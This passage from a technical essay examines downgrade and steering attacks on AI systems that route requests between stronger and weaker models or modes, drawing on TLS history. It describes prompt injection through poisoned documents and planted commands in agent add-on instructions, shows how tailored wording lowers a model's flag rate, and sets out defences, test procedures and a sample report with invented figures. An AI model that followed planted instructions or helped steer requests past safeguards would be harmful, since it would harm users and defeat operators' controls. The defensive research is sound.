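Finally, Moriarty and Farrell (2021) banned both old versions in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, reasoning that fewer versions and fewer fallbacks leave less to attack. The ban also made the 2015 signal obsolete and left some old systems unable to connect. It came 13 years after TLS 1.2 appeared. By then, even the tamper protection in the old versions relied on an outdated hash function, so keeping a weak mode had also weakened the check on whether an attacker had forced a connection into it.

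### What carries over, and what doesn't

An AI operator can have its gateway attach the preferred model's name and the reason for the switch whenever it passes a request to a backup model. A separate component can then check whether the preferred model is really unavailable. In the LiteLLM case, one customer's refused requests pushed another customer onto a backup, and this check would have found the preferred model's servers working normally. The operator can also sign the record of the decision so that a middleman can't change the mode unnoticed.

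Möller and colleagues advised browsers to fall back one protocol version at a time, because skipping a version gives up its better security. An operator with several fallback models can likewise put the best-protected one first, and drop any that don't meet the limit.

The parallel doesn't extend to the risk score, because a server can check whether it supports a newer version, while a risk score is only an estimate. A signature can prove that the classifier returned 0.2 and that nobody altered the number afterwards, but not that 0.2 was an accurate estimate of the request's risk.

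TLS also assumes that the browser and the server are honest and that the attacker sits between them, but a user who steers an AI service is at one end of the connection. Engineers agree on which TLS versions are better. AI modes have no single ranking, because the weaker model that suits a question about weapons may be wrong for a person in distress.

### Verified identity in place of guessed intent

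A company can authenticate a user but not a risk score, so a system can be made harder to steer by basing its mode on who the user is. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to attack it, and the text doesn't show which. Rewording a request doesn't change who sent it, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it when the decision depends on identity.

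Both large companies now run access programmes for security work. In August 2026 TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported two tiers at OpenAI, called Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Red requires a separate approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the network addresses they will use, so anyone who stole a key would have to send requests from one of those addresses.

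Anthropic's programme has a Defense tier and a Red Team tier. Anthropic says that applicants describe their security work, undergo identity checks and attest to their own security controls, and that individual applicants can get only the Defense tier.

Verification loosens the restrictions on a customer but does not remove them all. In an email about the programme, Anthropic (2026) explained that work such as ransomware development stays blocked whatever a customer's status, and that approved customers can still meet false positives, which they can report through a form. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that GPT-6 Cyber also came with stricter guardrails against misuse.

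The main weakness is that a verified account can do things its owner never wanted. If a verified analyst's agent opens a poisoned document, the planted text can direct the agent, which holds the analyst's extra permissions. OpenAI therefore tells developers to check that each sensitive action is within the approved scope before it runs, to limit file and network access with independent controls, and to block the action if nobody is available to review it.

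Thieves also have more reason to steal such accounts, because each is worth far more than an ordinary one. If a programme has 2,000 of them and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the operator should expect ten thefts a year.

Honest users lose some privacy. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that people objected quickly and loudly when Anthropic announced in June 2026 that some Claude users would have to upload government identification. That rule was not specific to security work. The security programme also requires participants to let Anthropic retain their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. A company with strict confidentiality duties may have to choose between using the stronger mode and keeping its promises to clients.

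### Limiting what one request can affect

An operator can score what the user typed separately from the pages, files and emails that the system fetched. Either score can restrict the current answer, but only the typed text counts towards restricting the account, so a planted document can disrupt one answer without making the victim lose access for a week.

Scoring the user's text separately from outside text works poorly when the two are hard to tell apart. An attacker can put the harmful request on a web page and type only an instruction to follow it. Counting every page the user names as the user's own text would catch this, but it would also hold victims responsible for poisoned pages they name. Text that people paste from elsewhere is also counted as typed. Separate scores are probably better suited to deciding who loses access than to deciding whether an answer is safe.

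Restricting one user instead of a whole organisation similarly limits the damage when the restricted mode is triggered. But users may still share a rate limit or a queue for human review.

A budget for strong-model queries limits how much steering can add to the cost. Suppose a user sends 100 queries a day, of which ten normally go to the strong model. At the earlier prices, steering all 100 to the strong model raises the daily cost from 290 units to 2,000. With a limit of 20 strong-model queries a day, the cost can reach at most 480 units, about 1.7 times the normal amount.

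But a budget gives attackers a new way to steer the system down to the weak model. If an outsider's planted text uses up a victim's allowance by noon, the victim gets only the weak model that afternoon. Honest users also reach the limit on days when their requests are unusually hard. An operator should also keep safety checks out of the budget, since an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance and then send a harmful request.

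An alarm on the switching rate catches larger attacks. If a service handles 1,000 queries an hour and normally sends 10 percent to the strong model, the hourly count will stay between about 70 and 130 nearly all the time, assuming only chance variation. With the alarm at 130, attackers could add around 30 strong-model queries in a typical hour without setting it off, which would raise the bill by about 20 percent. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes (students may ask about homework in the evening, for example), so the operator would have to raise the limit or accept false alarms. Hysteresis helps a little, because a system that rarely flips back and forth has a steadier normal rate.

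The alarm should alert a person without changing the mode. If it automatically switched the system to a stricter mode, an attacker could trigger it on purpose and restrict every user.

### A test procedure

These measures interact, so an operator needs to test the whole system:

1. List every mode that a request can reach, including the modes that follow a timeout, a failed check or an exhausted budget.
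2. Bypass the switch and send the same requests through each mode. Record how often the mode helps with harmful requests, how serious that help is, and how often it refuses harmless ones.
3. Have testers steer requests in each direction, and record the share that they move up, move down or keep out of the restrictive mode.
4. Divide the average cost under attack by the normal average cost.
5. Have testers plant text where another user's system will read it. Record how often this trips a restriction, and multiply the number of people affected by the hours they lose.
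6. Repeat the tests after each change to a model, classifier or threshold, and include a category of attack that the designers did not use.

The testers should know the thresholds, the defences and, where possible, the scores. They should also know which model they face, because an attacker who steers a router towards a known model has that knowledge too. Bhatti and Vaddina studied agents that load add-on instructions containing planted commands. Attackers who had to use one wording against all the models did no better than a fixed attack. When attackers knew the model and chose the wording to suit it, the rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged the commands fell from 22.6 to 3.0 percent.

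An operator can't tell from a lower flag rate alone whether an attack made the system more or less harmful. In a further calculation, Bhatti and Vaddina gave a fallback model each task that the first model hadn't flagged. The same attack lowered the system's harm by 4.9 to 10.6 percentage points when one particularly resistant model was among the fallbacks, and raised it by 2.3 to 8.9 points when that model was excluded.

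Low attack success rates can also mislead. No attack succeeded in 130 runs under each of four policies, such as having no network access or having to ask the user first. The comparable rate without a policy was 47 percent. But after Bhatti and Vaddina matched the conditions more closely, only ten of the runs were informative, and with so few, the true success rate could be as high as 31 percent. The logs also contained no sign that anything had mechanically blocked an action. The agents may have read the policy and declined to act, and an attacker's wording can change that behaviour. A tester should therefore make the agent attempt a forbidden action and confirm that the attempt fails.

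To decide whether switching is worthwhile, the operator also needs to compare it fairly with a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the test results. On one set of safety tests, choosing the single model afterwards made it look 0.3 to 3 percentage points better on familiar categories of request and 4.5 to 11.3 points better on new ones.

Outside testers are useful because they try things the designers didn't expect. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and has proposed a common scale for rating the severity of each bypass. Without severity ratings, a count of bypasses would give a trick that unlocks one mild answer the same weight as one that unlocks everything.

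### A sample report

A programming assistant might send 20 percent of its queries to a strong model, at 20 units each, and the rest to a weak one, at 1 unit each. If planted text triggers the assistant's restriction, a customer's whole organisation of 50 people loses access for a day.

After a first round of tests, the operator improves the weak model's safeguards, which adds 0.5 units to each of its queries. The operator also caps the strong model's share of each user's queries at 40 percent and changes the restriction so that fetched text can affect only one user for one hour. The figures are invented but follow from the formulas above.

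| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queries steered up from the weak model | 90% | 90% until the budget runs out |
| Harmful requests steered to the weak model | 80% | 80% |
| Normal cost per query | 4.8 units | 5.2 units |
| Cost per query under attack | 18.5 units (× 3.9) | 8.9 units (× 1.7) |
| Strong model's failures on 1,000 harmful requests | 5 | 5 |
| Weak model's failures on 1,000 harmful requests | 50 | 10 |
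| Failure rate under steering | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Planted documents that trip the restriction | 12 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Lockout per successful trip | 1,200 user-hours | 1 user-hour |
| Harmless requests that the weak model refuses | 2% | 3% |

Attackers can steer the mode as easily as before, but they gain much less from it. In exchange, ordinary use costs 8 percent more, and the weak model refuses one more harmless request in every hundred.

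The operator can't yet claim that every mode meets a limit of 1 percent. Ten failures in 1,000 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, and even the strong model's five failures are compatible with a rate as high as 1.2 percent. In a test of this size, a mode would have to fail three times or fewer for the operator to be reasonably confident that it meets the limit. Attackers will also invent requests that the test didn't include.
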